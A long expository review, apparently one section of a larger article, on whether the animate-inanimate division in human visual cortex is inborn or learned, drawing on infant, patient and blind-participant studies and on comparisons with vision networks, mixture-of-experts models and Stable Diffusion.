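Faces and bodies are made of simpler features, such as curves and textures. In *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) tested whether such features can produce the animate-inanimate division when people do not recognise the object. They used a computer program to turn photographs of animals and man-made objects into "texforms", blurry-looking images that keep some of the original texture and overall form but cannot be identified.

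Texforms made from animals and from objects still evoked the large-scale patterns of animacy and real-world size in visual cortex. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of a convolutional network predicted the responses well. The cortex can therefore produce much of the animacy division without recognising an animal, which makes it less likely that the division depends on knowing whether something is alive or can think.

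He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, used pictures of animals and tools that were similar in their simple features. They measured each picture with a "gist" descriptor, which divides the picture into a grid of 16 squares and measures how strongly the image varies in each square at eight orientations and four levels of detail, giving 512 numbers. They chose 16 animals and 16 tools, with 16 photographs of each, so that an animal and a tool of the same general shape differed no more by this measure than two animals or two tools of that shape.

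The areas that prefer animals and those that prefer tools kept their preferences with these pictures. A second experiment, with another 20 people and a different task, replicated the main findings. He and colleagues conclude that the way people categorize or interpret a picture probably influences these areas, as well as its visual features.

The texform result is compatible with this conclusion, since simple features may be enough to evoke the division even if other things can evoke it too. But the gist descriptor is coarse, and an animal's eye barely changes it because the eye takes up only a small part of one square. The remaining preference for animals could therefore come from faces and limbs as much as from meaning, especially since the animals included mammals and birds.

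He and colleagues also found that response patterns in the areas that prefer animals best fitted a model in which animals resemble one another, while tools resemble neither animals nor other tools. In the areas that prefer tools, the reverse was true. This fits the monkey recordings, in which inanimate objects formed little structure and no cell was selective for the whole inanimate class. "Inanimate" may therefore be more a name for everything that does not evoke an animal-like response than a category the cortex represents.

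### The definitions that remain open

Human visual cortex separates fruit and mushrooms from animals, responds to insects in a weakly animal-like way, groups cow-shaped mugs with cows, and can respond to a moving triangle as if it were alive. None of the five definitions in the table at the start predicts all four results. Defining animacy as being alive gets almost all of them wrong. Agency can explain the insects and the triangle but not the mug. Resemblance to human faces and bodies can explain the insects and perhaps the mug, but not the triangle.

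The cortex may respond to more than one of these properties. Areas towards the back could detect visual features typical of animals, and areas further forward could combine them with information about what the animal might do. This would fit the positions that Thorat and colleagues found for categorizability and agency, and it would explain why Bracci and colleagues could separate real animals from look-alikes only in the front part. The ability to move is also still a candidate, because it ranked first around the face and body areas in the comparison by Stoinski and colleagues.

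Agency and human likeness are the hardest pair to tell apart. Testing them would require pictures that separate the two, such as dolls, which have human faces but no minds, and octopuses, which many people consider intelligent but which look nothing like us. A network can distinguish animals from objects in ordinary photographs and still differ from the cortex on all of these cases, so the shared division alone does not show that they share a concept.

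## Whether the division is inborn or learned

Nearly all the people in the experiments described so far were adults, and the monkeys and dogs had also spent years looking at animals and objects. Caramazza and Shelton (1998) argue in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* that evolution gave the brain separate systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things. The alternative is that the brain starts with general-purpose circuits and learns the division from experience, because things with eyes also tend to have legs and fur and to move by themselves.

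### Patients who lose their knowledge of animals

Caramazza and Shelton based their case on category-specific deficits, in which brain damage impairs a person's knowledge of one kind of thing far more than of others. In *Concepts and Categories*, Mahon and Caramazza (2009) put the number of reported cases at over a hundred. Most of these patients had more trouble with living things than with non-living ones. Two of them, EW and KC, were worse at naming animals than at naming artefacts or fruit and vegetables. They also had trouble with questions such as whether a whale has legs, but answered similar questions about other things normally. The damage therefore affected what they knew about animals, not only their ability to see or name them. EW could not reliably tell pictures of real animals from pictures of invented ones. KC did fairly well on that task, so a person can lose knowledge of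 animals while still recognising their shapes.

The main rival explanation was the sensory/functional theory of Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues. It holds that the brain stores knowledge by type, with appearance in one system and use in another. People identify animals mostly by how they look and tools mostly by what they are for, so damage to the visual system would seem to remove animals. Mahon and Caramazza list three predictions from a computer model of this theory and describe patients who contradict each one:

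- Deficits should be no finer than living against non-living, but some patients have trouble only with animals and others only with fruit and vegetables.
- Patients who lose animals should lose knowledge of their appearance above all, but they lose other facts about animals as well.
- Patients who lose visual knowledge should do worst with living things, but one such patient was, if anything, worse with non-living things.

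These cases favour separate systems for animals and plants, a division also found in visual cortex. But many of the patients still know that a picture of a dog shows an animal and just can't say which one. They have lost distinctions among animals but kept the division between animals and things.

The deficits also don't establish whether the systems are inborn or learned. The patients had learned about animals for decades before the damage, and learning might have gathered that knowledge in one part of the brain. Mahon and Caramazza describe a family of theories, including the work of Rogers and McClelland, in which knowledge is organised only by which properties occur together in the world. On these theories, damage can impair a whole category because its members share so many properties, even if there is no inborn system for it.

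### How visual cortex could learn categories

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* argues that visual cortex learns the division. It notes that newborn macaques have no face-selective areas and need experience with faces to develop them. Newborn primates do prefer to look at face-like images, but such a simple preference could just ensure that the cortex receives many faces to learn from.

If the map is learned, there must also be some reason why the face area is in roughly the same place in everyone. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes one proposal, in which the cortex has inborn preferences for simple properties: the centre or the edge of the visual field, particular tilts, fine or coarse detail, and curved or straight lines. People look directly at faces, and faces are curved, so learning would tend to put the face area where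 the cortex already favours curves and the centre of the visual field. Animals could acquire a regular place on the map in the same way, without any inborn representation of animals.

Written words are a clear example of a learned category. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, note that responses specific to written words appear only when children learn to read. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved a system for it. This shows that cortex can learn a category, but not that it learned the division between animate and inanimate things.

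### Two-month-olds in a scanner

Very young infants provide a more direct test. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, used fMRI to scan 130 awake infants at about two months and 65 at about nine months, many of them the same children. After discarding data with too much head movement, they compared the remaining 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds with 17 adults.

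The infants saw 36 pictures, three each of cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. Each picture doubled in size over three seconds to hold their attention, while nursery rhymes played through headphones. The researchers left out human faces and scenes as categories because earlier studies had found responses to them in infants.

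Because a single infant's data are very noisy, O'Doherty and colleagues correlated the response patterns of different infants with one another and averaged the results, which keeps only what the infants have in common. They compared the resulting matrix with a model in which animals resemble other animals and things resemble other things. To reduce the influence of simple visual differences, they used a partial correlation, which removes whatever the model shares with the measured size, elongation, colour and compactness of the pictures.

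| Ventral visual cortex | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| correlation with animate against inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| correlation with large against small inanimate objects | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
| noise ceiling | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.907 |

Animacy was present at two months, and its correlation nearly tripled by nine months. Differences in noise cannot explain most of that increase, because the noise ceiling rose by less than a fifth. The main findings also held in smaller groups of infants who had moved less.

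Animacy was not clearly the first division to develop. At two months, the cortex already grouped pictures of the same basic kind, such as different squirrels, about as strongly as it grouped animals. The theory that networks learn broad splits before fine ones would predict a stage with animacy but no basic categories. Such a stage could have ended before the first scan, but the study has no evidence of it. After two months, the animacy distinction sharpened most.

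The categories also did not develop in the order in which signals pass through the visual system. The lateral occipital cortex, on the side of the brain, comes before the front part of ventral cortex in that order and responds strongly to objects in adults, but in infants it showed no organisation by category or animacy. Its responses were almost completely inconsistent across two-month-olds, with a reliability of 0.03 against 0.96 in adults, although its raw signal was similar in quality to that of early visual cortex.

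#### The choice of pictures

O'Doherty and colleagues first showed adults a larger set of pictures, then chose 36 of them, looking for those that produced the strongest and most separable responses while following the known organisation of visual cortex. The same 17 adults were also the comparison group, so the adult correlation of 0.657 is probably too high for pictures in general. This does not affect the increase between two and nine months, but all the infants saw pictures selected to bring out divisions like animacy.

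The rubber duck fell among the animals at every age, and the researchers counted it as animate when they plotted the responses. A grouping that includes a toy duck is based on animal appearance, like the one Bracci and colleagues found in adults with cow-shaped mugs. If this grouping is real at two months, infants have the bias before they understand any words. That would rule out Duyck and colleagues' suggestion that it depends on adults calling toy animals by the names of real ones. But the duck is only one kind of object, and the plots for the three ages started from a shared arrangement, which may have helped to keep it in the same place.

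The four visual features are also a crude control because they omit texture and curvature, which help produce the animacy pattern in adults. In two-month-olds, early visual cortex also matched the category models to some extent, which suggests that visual features outside the four contributed to the match.

#### Comparing infants with networks

The same study compared the infants' responses with three versions of AlexNet. One had random weights, another was trained to label photographs, and the third was trained on photographs without labels. The training photographs were far more varied than what a two-month-old has seen.

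The network trained with labels matched the infants' visual cortex better than the untrained one at both ages. The network trained without labels showed a similar pattern, and ventral cortex most resembled its deeper layers. Some of its layers matched the ventral cortex of infants better than that of adults. A system can therefore learn the features in an infant's cortex from unlabeled pictures.

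The infants need not have learned the categories in two months, because evolution can also adapt a brain to regularities in what animals see. O'Doherty and colleagues give the example of cells in the retina that pick out edges, and propose that the categories may have evolved in a similar way. They find it notable that the categories appear so early, when infants still have blurry sight and poor colour vision.

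A two-month-old has still been awake for several hundred hours. Yan and colleagues cite measurements from head-mounted cameras showing that faces make up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months. Infants in Dublin, where the study took place, probably see few crabs or squirrels, but a system that has learned about human eyes and faces might also respond to a squirrel's. Some of the infants were born early and had been seeing for longer than their stated age, which the researchers counted from the due date, but the results held without them. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the categories are inborn or learned very quickly.

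### Categories that appear later

Yan and colleagues recorded EEG from 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months and reached a different conclusion. They showed the infants grey photographs of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars, matched as far as possible for brightness, contrast and detail. A new picture appeared about 4.3 times a second, and every fifth one came from the same category. If the brain distinguishes that category from the others, the EEG contains a rhythm at one-fifth of the picture rate.

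The researchers found no reliable rhythm for faces at 3 to 4 months, but did find one at 4 to 6 months. Reliable responses to limbs and corridors appeared at 6 to 8 months. They conclude that infants learn the categories, and the order fits what infants see, since hands take up more of their view as they get older. But a late start does not by itself establish learning, because unlearned traits such as teeth also appear months after birth.

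The experiment did not test animacy, and the late ages it found need not conflict with the fMRI results. Scalp electrodes may pick up more from the side of the brain, where O'Doherty and colleagues also found late development. The speed of the pictures may also explain the difference. In *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, four-month-olds responded to categories at four pictures a second about as well as nine-month-olds did at twelve. Yan and colleagues therefore showed pictures at close to the speed at which the youngest infants might start to miss categories, whereas the infants in the scanner had three seconds for each picture. Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026), in *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, suggest that the visual hierarchy may be largely in place at birth, but that immature connections slow the information passing through it.

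#### Where infants look

A distinction in the cortex may not affect an infant's behavior. Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, showed infants aged 4, 10 and 19 months pairs of pictures for five seconds at a time. They measured how different the objects seemed to the infant by the difference in looking time between the two pictures, then compared these differences with six models, including ones based on animacy, faces versus bodies, and natural versus artificial objects.

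Four-month-olds looked longer at whichever picture was larger, more compact or less elongated. At 10 months, only animacy explained where the infants looked. By 19 months, they also distinguished humans from other animals and had several finer categories. These results suggest that animacy begins to guide behaviour between 4 and 10 months, well after it appears in the cortex.

But in a second experiment, Spriet and colleagues gave all the objects the same number of pixels, tested 24 new four-month-olds, and found the division at that age too. Animacy was now the only model that explained the infants' looking, and its effect was at least as large as in the ten-month-olds. A preference for faces may have contributed, but did not fully account for the effect. Four-month-olds can therefore distinguish animate from inanimate objects, but they ignored the distinction when one picture was bigger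 than the other. A press release from CNRS, the French research organisation where the team works, *What lies behind a baby's eyes*, concludes that humans are "born with" this predisposition, but the youngest infants in the study already had four months of visual experience.

Behavioural studies fit the idea that animacy comes first better than the brain scans do. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* describes an experiment that tracked which toys children touched one after another. At 18 months, they separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses. The results depend on the task, however. Spriet and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of three or four months learned a narrow category, such as dogs, after seeing many examples. Infants may be able to learn narrow categories during an experiment long before they use them unprompted.

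By seven months, infants connect how animals look with how they move. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, infants saw two objects, such as a dog and a truck, and then a shadow that moved like either an animal or a machine. They looked longer when the object revealed afterwards did not fit the movement. Infants could learn the category partly from movement, or an inborn sensitivity to movement could help them learn which shapes belong to animals.

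### People blind from birth

If the division in visual cortex comes from seeing animals and things, people who have never seen should lack it. Bradford Mahon and colleagues tested this in 2009. In sighted people, the outer side of ventral cortex responds more strongly to animals and the inner side to artefacts. According to the position paper *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, they found the same arrangement in people blind from birth. They proposed that inborn connections to other parts of the brain determine where each category is processed. The position paper also lists objections, including studies that question how specific the arrangement is to animals and artefacts even in sighted people.

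Van den Hurk and colleagues tested finer categories in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex does not require visual experience* (2017). They scanned 14 people blind from birth while playing them sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and compared them with 20 sighted people who heard sounds and saw pictures. Activity patterns in the blind participants' ventral cortex distinguished the four kinds of sound, and a classifier trained on those patterns could also predict which category of picture a sighted person was seeing. The findings held for the participants born without eyes, who had never perceived any light. Patterns in primary visual cortex also distinguished the sounds, but a classifier trained on them could not predict the category of picture.

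None of the four categories was animals in general. A difference between two responses can also arise in more than one way. In blind people, the parahippocampal place area responds more to waves on a beach than to laughter or crying. Saccone, LNU and Bedny (2024), in *In blindness, PPA-like responses to scene sounds are driven by stronger deactivation*, attribute this to a stronger drop in activity for human voices, with no activation for scenes. A classifier can use such a difference as well as one caused by activation for scenes, but the difference would not show that the area has kept its usual function.

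*Preference for animate domain sounds in the fusiform gyrus of blind individuals* reports that ventral areas preferring inanimate things keep that preference in blind people and when the input is sound or touch, whereas the preference for animate things is robust mainly in vision. The study did find that sounds of human facial expressions activated the region where the fusiform face area normally lies. It proposes that non-visual input can activate an object's representation if the object's shape is closely tied to actions, as is true of most tools and of a laughing face, but not of most animals.

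Elsewhere in the brain, blind people do show a distinction between animals and things. In *Neural specialization for living things does not require visual experience*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2023) had 21 blind and 22 sighted adults listen to pairs of words and judge how similar their meanings were. In both groups, part of the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, responded more to the names of birds and mammals than to the names of places. They also found a preference for places in ventral cortex in both groups. They suggest that the representation of animacy may be innate.

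A blind adult has still heard dogs bark, stroked cats and taken part in decades of conversation about animals, any of which could teach the distinction between animate and inanimate things. The results for ventral cortex are harder to explain by inborn visual preferences, such as one for curvature, because these cannot organise a cortex that never receives an image. Inborn connections remain a possible explanation. O'Doherty and colleagues cite evidence that the areas that later respond to particular categories already have their long-range connections in early infancy. Such connections could determine where responses to faces, tools or animals develop, but the brain would still have to learn the categories themselves.

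## Animacy in vision networks

Researchers can't control everything an infant sees, but they can choose every photograph and label that a network receives. They can therefore test whether the division between animals and things depends on labels, and whether it depends on a particular mix of photographs. Most experiments so far have tested the effect of labels.

### What labels added in 2014

The results of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's 2014 comparison favoured training with labels. Of the 37 representations compared, 27 came from separate and mostly simple models. Some of these models used hand-designed features, such as colour histograms, and others had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet, which had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, matched IT most closely. The table gives the rank correlation between each representation's dissimilarities and those of human IT, for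 the pictures from the 2008 study.

| Representation | Correlation with human IT |
|---|---|
| best of the 27 separate models | 0.14 |
| all 27 combined | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, output layer | 0.13 |
| one animate-inanimate score computed from layer 7 | 0.25 |
| all layers and three category scores, reweighted | 0.38 |
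| noise ceiling | 0.26 to 0.48 |

Even layer 7 fell just short of the noise ceiling. A linear classifier could tell animals from things in that layer with 96% accuracy, but category divisions shaped the layer's overall arrangement less than they did in IT. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a division is dominant.

To close the gap, the researchers trained three classifiers on layer 7 with a separate set of labelled pictures. These separated animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else, and each gave every picture a single score. The animate-inanimate score alone matched human IT about as well as the whole of layer 7, which shows that one coarse division can produce much of such a match. The researchers then weighted the layers and the three scores to fit the brain data, and tested the fit on pictures they had left out. This combination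 reached the noise ceiling, but only after the researchers had strengthened the animacy division themselves.

The comparison also could not isolate the effect of labels. AlexNet had more layers than most of the other models and was trained on far more photographs. Two of the 27 simpler models also learned from labels, using 884 pictures marked as animate or inanimate. Their correlations with human IT were 0.06 and 0.08, lower than those of many models that used no labels.

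### The same network without labels

A fairer test removes the labels but keeps the same architecture and photographs. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, did this with AlexNet and ImageNet. They made five altered copies of each photograph and trained the network to move the copies' representations towards their average and away from those of the 4,096 most recent images.

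Photographs of the same kind of object ended up near each other anyway. When the researchers guessed a photograph's category from its 200 nearest neighbours, they were right 37% of the time, with 1,000 categories to choose from. The figure was 59% for a network trained with labels and 3.5% for an untrained one.

Konkle and Alvarez then compared the networks with fMRI data for two sets of pictures. One set showed eight objects, some animate and some inanimate, at five orientations each, and the other showed 72 inanimate objects. In the front part of occipitotemporal cortex, the label-free networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variance for the first set, and the label-trained networks for 87%. For the second set, the figures were only 32% and 28%. Both kinds of network therefore failed to capture most of the finer differences among inanimate objects, and their high scores on the first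 set may partly reflect a coarse split between animals and inanimate objects.

To get these scores, the researchers modelled each voxel as a weighted combination of network units, then calculated dissimilarities from the predicted voxel responses. The weights can enlarge a distinction that is minor in the network itself, and even untrained networks scored much better with this method than without it. When the researchers compared dissimilarities directly, without this weighting, the label-free networks still did as well as the label-trained ones, except that they matched the front region less well for the set that included animals. Konkle and Alvarez attribute this weaker match to how the networks represent orientation. A weaker animacy division could also explain it, since the set varied both the objects and their orientations.

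Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet without labels and searched it for individual units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In the first layer after the convolutional layers, 36% of the units had such a preference. In an untrained network, 15% did, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to new pictures. Switching off the face units and switching off the scene units impaired recognition of different categories.

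Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested animacy more directly. They used 5,152 images in 40 groups to compare eight networks, trained on ImageNet without labels, with fMRI responses from 32 people. The networks' face units responded more strongly to animals than to large or small objects, as the fusiform face area does. This difference remained when the images were texforms, which are unrecognisable but preserve an object's texture and rough form. Across the 40 groups, the face units' average response correlated with that of the fusiform face area at 0.73, and at 0.59 without the faces.

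The networks differ from the brain in some ways. The fusiform face area responded more to cartoon faces, and to eyes alone, than to objects. Four of the eight networks responded more to objects than to cartoon faces, and three responded more to objects than to eyes. The networks seem to have learned the textures and curves that go with animals better than the shape of a face. A network trained without labels also lacked the human tendency to group a cow-shaped mug with cows. So a network trained without labels can develop a preference for animals and still identify them partly by different features than people use.

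### A network's objects on a flat map

Animacy also forms large, continuous zones on the surface of the cortex. A list of network units cannot reproduce these zones because the units have no positions. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, gave a network's representation a spatial layout. They started from the 4,096 units in the layer before the output of an AlexNet trained with labels, and added a 20-by-20 grid of map units.

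Each map unit has a preferred pattern of activity across the 4,096 network units. At the start, these preferred patterns are spread over the two directions of largest variance. The algorithm then goes through 50,000 photographs and gradually shifts the preferred patterns towards those the photographs evoke. The preferred patterns of neighbouring map units shift together, so they end up similar. The algorithm never receives the labels.

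When Doshi and Konkle tested the finished map with the pictures of big and small animals and objects from the three-zone study of human cortex, one large part responded more to animals and another responded more to objects. The same procedure produced no such layout from an untrained network. Texforms produced almost the same animacy map as the original pictures (correlation 0.93). The most face-selective units lay mainly in the animal zone, as in the brain.

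The map separated big animals from small ones, whereas the two share a zone in human cortex. A network trained on Ecoset, the collection with more everyday categories, came closer to the human layout. Training data can therefore affect how a network combines animacy with other properties, though Ecoset differs from ImageNet in its labels as well as its photographs.

### Experts that learn to share the work

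*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the division can arise without labels and from many different starting points. The study used mixture-of-experts networks, which contain several subnetworks called experts and a router that selects which experts process each picture. In these networks, every picture first passed through three shared blocks of layers. The router then selected two experts, and the network added their outputs, giving more weight to the expert the router scored higher.

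Tangtartharakul and Storrs built networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, making the experts smaller as their number increased so that the total size stayed about the same. They trained the networks by self-supervision on 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the STL-10 dataset. They added a penalty to reduce large imbalances in how much work the router gave each expert. They trained each design ten times from different random weights, producing 30 networks with 280 experts in all.

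In the trained networks, most experts received either mainly animate or mainly inanimate pictures. To find out what the experts had learned, the researchers used one picture of each of the 1,854 kinds of object in the THINGS collection. They sent every picture through every expert, regardless of the router's choices, and calculated a dissimilarity matrix for each expert from about 1.7 million pairs of pictures.

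They then correlated each expert's matrix with every other expert's across networks of the same design, which had 40 matrices in the four-expert case. They used a clustering algorithm to group experts with similar matrices and tried every number of groups from 2 to 15. Two groups gave the clearest separation. Sampled experts from one group responded most strongly to pictures that were mainly of animals and other organic, irregularly textured things, and those from the other group to pictures that were mainly of artificial objects with geometric shapes. The same split predominated in networks with 8 and 16 experts.

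#### Groups of experts and groups of pictures

This clustering sorted experts, whereas the cluster trees for monkey and human IT sorted pictures. It shows that the networks repeatedly divided their work in a similar way, but an expert that specialises in animals need not separate animals from things before making any other distinction. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also used Euclidean distances, which are sensitive to the strength of a response. If an expert responds strongly to animals and weakly to everything else, its patterns for animals can lie far apart while its patterns for things lie close together. An expert for artificial objects would show the reverse. The two groups may therefore partly reflect which pictures each expert responds to strongly. The search also began at two groups, so it could not have found that the experts formed no groups.

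In a separate analysis of one four-expert network, researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of categories apart using each expert's responses to pictures. For every expert, the classifiers separated animate from inanimate categories better than they separated two animate or two inanimate categories. This held for pictures from THINGS and for new pictures from STL-10. The division is therefore present within the experts, although the analysis measured how easily a classifier could read it, not how much variance it explained.

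#### Animals, food and fine patterns

The experts also responded to texture, shape and colour. Pictures from THINGS showed that one expert responded strongly to a grainy texture. It had seemed to respond to deer in tests with STL-10 because the deer photographs shared that texture.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs measured such preferences using 66 properties that earlier researchers had derived from 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. For a four-expert network, they calculated which properties best predicted the router's choices and which best predicted the strength of each expert's response.

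| Expert | Pictures the router favours for it | Pictures it responds to most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | furnishings, electronics, metallic or artificial things | electronics, black things, transport |
| 1 | animals, powdery or earthy things, food | fine-grained patterns, repetitive or spiky things, animals |
| 2 | furnishings, transport, electronics | transport, long or thin things, electronics |
| 3 | animals, food, body parts | animals, body parts, flying things or sky |

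The properties explained 42% to 54% of the variance in the router's preferences, but only 13% to 20% of the variance in the experts' responses. The table therefore has no labels for much of what the experts respond to.

The routing also does not follow the boundary found in visual cortex. The router sent food to both of the experts that received animals, whereas fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side in the 2008 brain data. A division between natural and artificial things would describe the routing at least as well as one between animate and inanimate things.

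### The photographs in STL-10

Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that the split probably arises because animacy is "the largest source of variance in natural image statistics". If so, any system that learns to tell images apart would tend to develop the same split. They did not measure this variance, and their training photographs are a poor sample for testing the idea.

Academic Torrents' *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset* lists ten labelled classes, of which six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, horse and monkey) and four are vehicles (airplane, car, ship and truck). The networks learned from the collection's unlabelled photographs, which also include other animals, such as bears and rabbits, and other vehicles, such as trains and buses. Stanford, which publishes the collection, describes these photographs as coming from a "similar but different distribution". The similarity is deliberate,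 because they are meant to teach a program about images before it is trained on the few labelled ones.

Each labelled class has the same number of photographs, so 60% of the labelled set shows animals. Animacy therefore contributes 96% of the variance it would with an even split. The exact share among the 100,000 unlabelled photographs is unknown, but if it is similar, the collection is close to ideal for making animacy a major source of variance. The penalty for uneven work may also have helped, because dividing the photographs by animacy would share them out almost equally.

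The collection also has an unusually narrow range of inanimate objects. If most of them are vehicles, a network can learn to separate animals from vehicles without learning how animals differ from spoons, chairs or mushrooms. It could also use typical backgrounds, such as sky, sea and roads, to tell aeroplanes, ships and trucks from a deer in a field.

Training without labels also left people's categories in the experiment. According to git-disl's *stl10 datset*, the pictures in STL-10 came from labelled examples in ImageNet. The networks never received those labels, but people had collected and sorted the photographs by what they showed.

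All 30 networks learned from this one collection. The repeated runs show that the split does not depend on the initial random weights or the number of experts, but not whether it would appear with different photographs. The linear theory of learning also predicts that networks will agree in this way if they start from small weights and share their training data. Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge that the experts' specialities probably depend on the training images, and propose training on broader collections such as Ecoset.

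"Variance in natural image statistics" is also a problematic explanation. In the 2014 comparison, dissimilarities between the raw pixels of the pictures did not correlate significantly with those in human IT, and only a few of the simpler models grouped the animals together at all. Animacy was therefore not an obvious source of variance in those images before a brain or a network had processed them. It might be the largest source of variance among the features that a network learns, but those features depend on the training. Self-supervised training, for example, teaches a network to ignore changes in colour, position and scale. Showing that natural images themselves favour animacy would require the same result from many image collections and several kinds of training.

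### Changing what the photographs contain

The images used to train a network can strongly shape how it represents animals. In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) used pictures of six animals and the six places where they typically live, such as a polar bear and an icy landscape. In four networks trained on ImageNet, the middle layers separated the animals from the places, but the last layers put each animal near its own habitat. Human visual cortex kept animals and places apart, and the link between each animal and its habitat appeared only in frontal and parietal areas.

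The researchers then trained AlexNet on smaller sets of images in which they controlled how regularly each kind of object appeared with one kind of background. At 0%, objects of the same kind were no more likely to share a background than objects of different kinds, and at 100%, objects of the same kind always shared one. The researchers trained five networks at each level and measured how strongly a late layer linked each animal to its habitat.

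| Regularity of object and background in training | Strength of the learned link |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 58% | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.32 |

When the training images had no regular pairing of objects and backgrounds, the networks learned no link between them. The link grew stronger as the pairing became more regular, and even arbitrary pairings had strong effects. A network can therefore learn a relation that exists only in its training photographs, so agreement between networks trained on the same photographs is weak evidence about the world outside them. The experiment does not show that the animacy division has the same origin, because these networks were trained with labels and the experiment manipulated backgrounds, not the number of animals.

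Most of the label-free networks were trained on ImageNet, which is biased toward animals. Bracci and colleagues note its high percentage of animal images, and about 90 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

Konkle and Alvarez came closest to testing whether such a bias matters. They trained label-free networks on a different collection of objects, on scenes, on human faces, and on mixtures of all three, then compared each network with the brain data. Most of these changes made very little difference, but the network trained only on faces matched occipitotemporal cortex clearly less well for the picture set that included both animals and things. For the 72 inanimate objects, it matched the front region no worse than the network trained on ImageNet did.

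The good result for scenes is weak evidence that a brain-like representation does not depend on the many animals in ImageNet. But Konkle and Alvarez measured the overall match with the brain, using the same flexible weighting as before, and a network could still match well even if its own animacy division were weaker. They also did not control how many animals appeared in the scene photographs.

Janini and Cichy found that the scene units in their networks preferred empty rooms to single pieces of furniture, even though only 0.2% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs showed an empty room. But about a third of the sample showed a scene that a person could walk through, so the networks had plenty of related examples to learn from.

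None of these experiments varied the share of animals in the training photographs and measured the effect on the animate-inanimate division. A test could reduce that share from a half to a tenth and then to a hundredth, while keeping the architecture, the training method and the number of photographs the same. Animals and things would need similar backgrounds, the things would need to include plants and food as well as artifacts, and every network would need to be tested on the same balanced set of pictures. If only the number of animals mattered, the variance that animacy contributed during training would fall to 36% of its maximum at one animal in ten, and to 4% at one in a hundred. A network that still separated animals from things first at those levels would be much stronger evidence than another run on STL-10 that the division does not depend only on the number of animals.

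## Animacy in image generators and language models

Vision networks learn to tell pictures apart, with or without labels. Image generators and language models learn to produce images or text, so if they also separate animals from things, a network does not need a sorting task to acquire that division. Most studies have tested only whether a probe can read animacy from these systems, not whether animacy is their first division.

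### Reading animacy from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written prompts in three stages. The text encoder of CLIP, the network that learned to match pictures with captions, turns the prompt into numbers. A second network, a U-Net, starts from random noise and uses CLIP's output to remove some of it at each step. A decoder then turns the result into a picture.

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) tests how well each stage of the image generator matches human judgements. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear", that people had already rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times with different noise and trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from each of 12 layers in CLIP. They also trained probes on the U-Net's narrowest layer and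 on its output at each of 50 steps. They tested all the probes on nouns left out of the training.

Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the U-Net's final output. Twenty-six of the attributes concerned animacy, such as having legs, being able to swim, being a predator and having feelings. At every stage, the average error was lower for these attributes than for the others, and higher than average for simple visual features such as curved lines.

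The low error for animacy may come partly from the ratings. Few everyday nouns name something with paws or a beak, and the study's error measure does not correct for such lopsided ratings. Suppose 10% of the nouns score 5 for having paws and the rest score 1. A probe that ignores its input and always answers the average, 1.4, has a typical error of 1.2. If half the nouns scored 5, the average would be 3 and always answering it would give an error of 2. For feathers, the ratings were so lopsided that the probe on CLIP's output failed the significance test in part of the data. Animacy is readable throughout Stable Diffusion, but it may not be more readable than other attributes. The study did not cluster the nouns or measure how much variance animacy explained.

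### What the generator takes from captions

The probes' error was lowest at CLIP's last layer, before the U-Net began making a picture. At the U-Net's output, the error rose over the early steps and then levelled off. At the U-Net's narrowest layer, the error hardly changed, probably because CLIP's output enters just before that layer. The U-Net's output also mixed attributes together, with about 20% of attribute pairs unrelated in the human ratings but related in the probes, compared with 4% for CLIP. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the human-like structure and the U-Net acts as a "visual decoder" for it.

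Stable Diffusion is weak evidence that learning to make pictures produces the animacy division, because its U-Net receives information from CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and people who write captions already distinguish animals from objects. A probe on the U-Net could succeed just by detecting the distinction that CLIP passed on.

The comparison favours CLIP in one way, because a linear probe works poorly when the same animal can appear anywhere in a picture and in any pose. The U-Net's output is close to a compressed picture, so a bear in it can vary in both ways. The U-Net could therefore have learned more about animals than a linear probe of its output detects.

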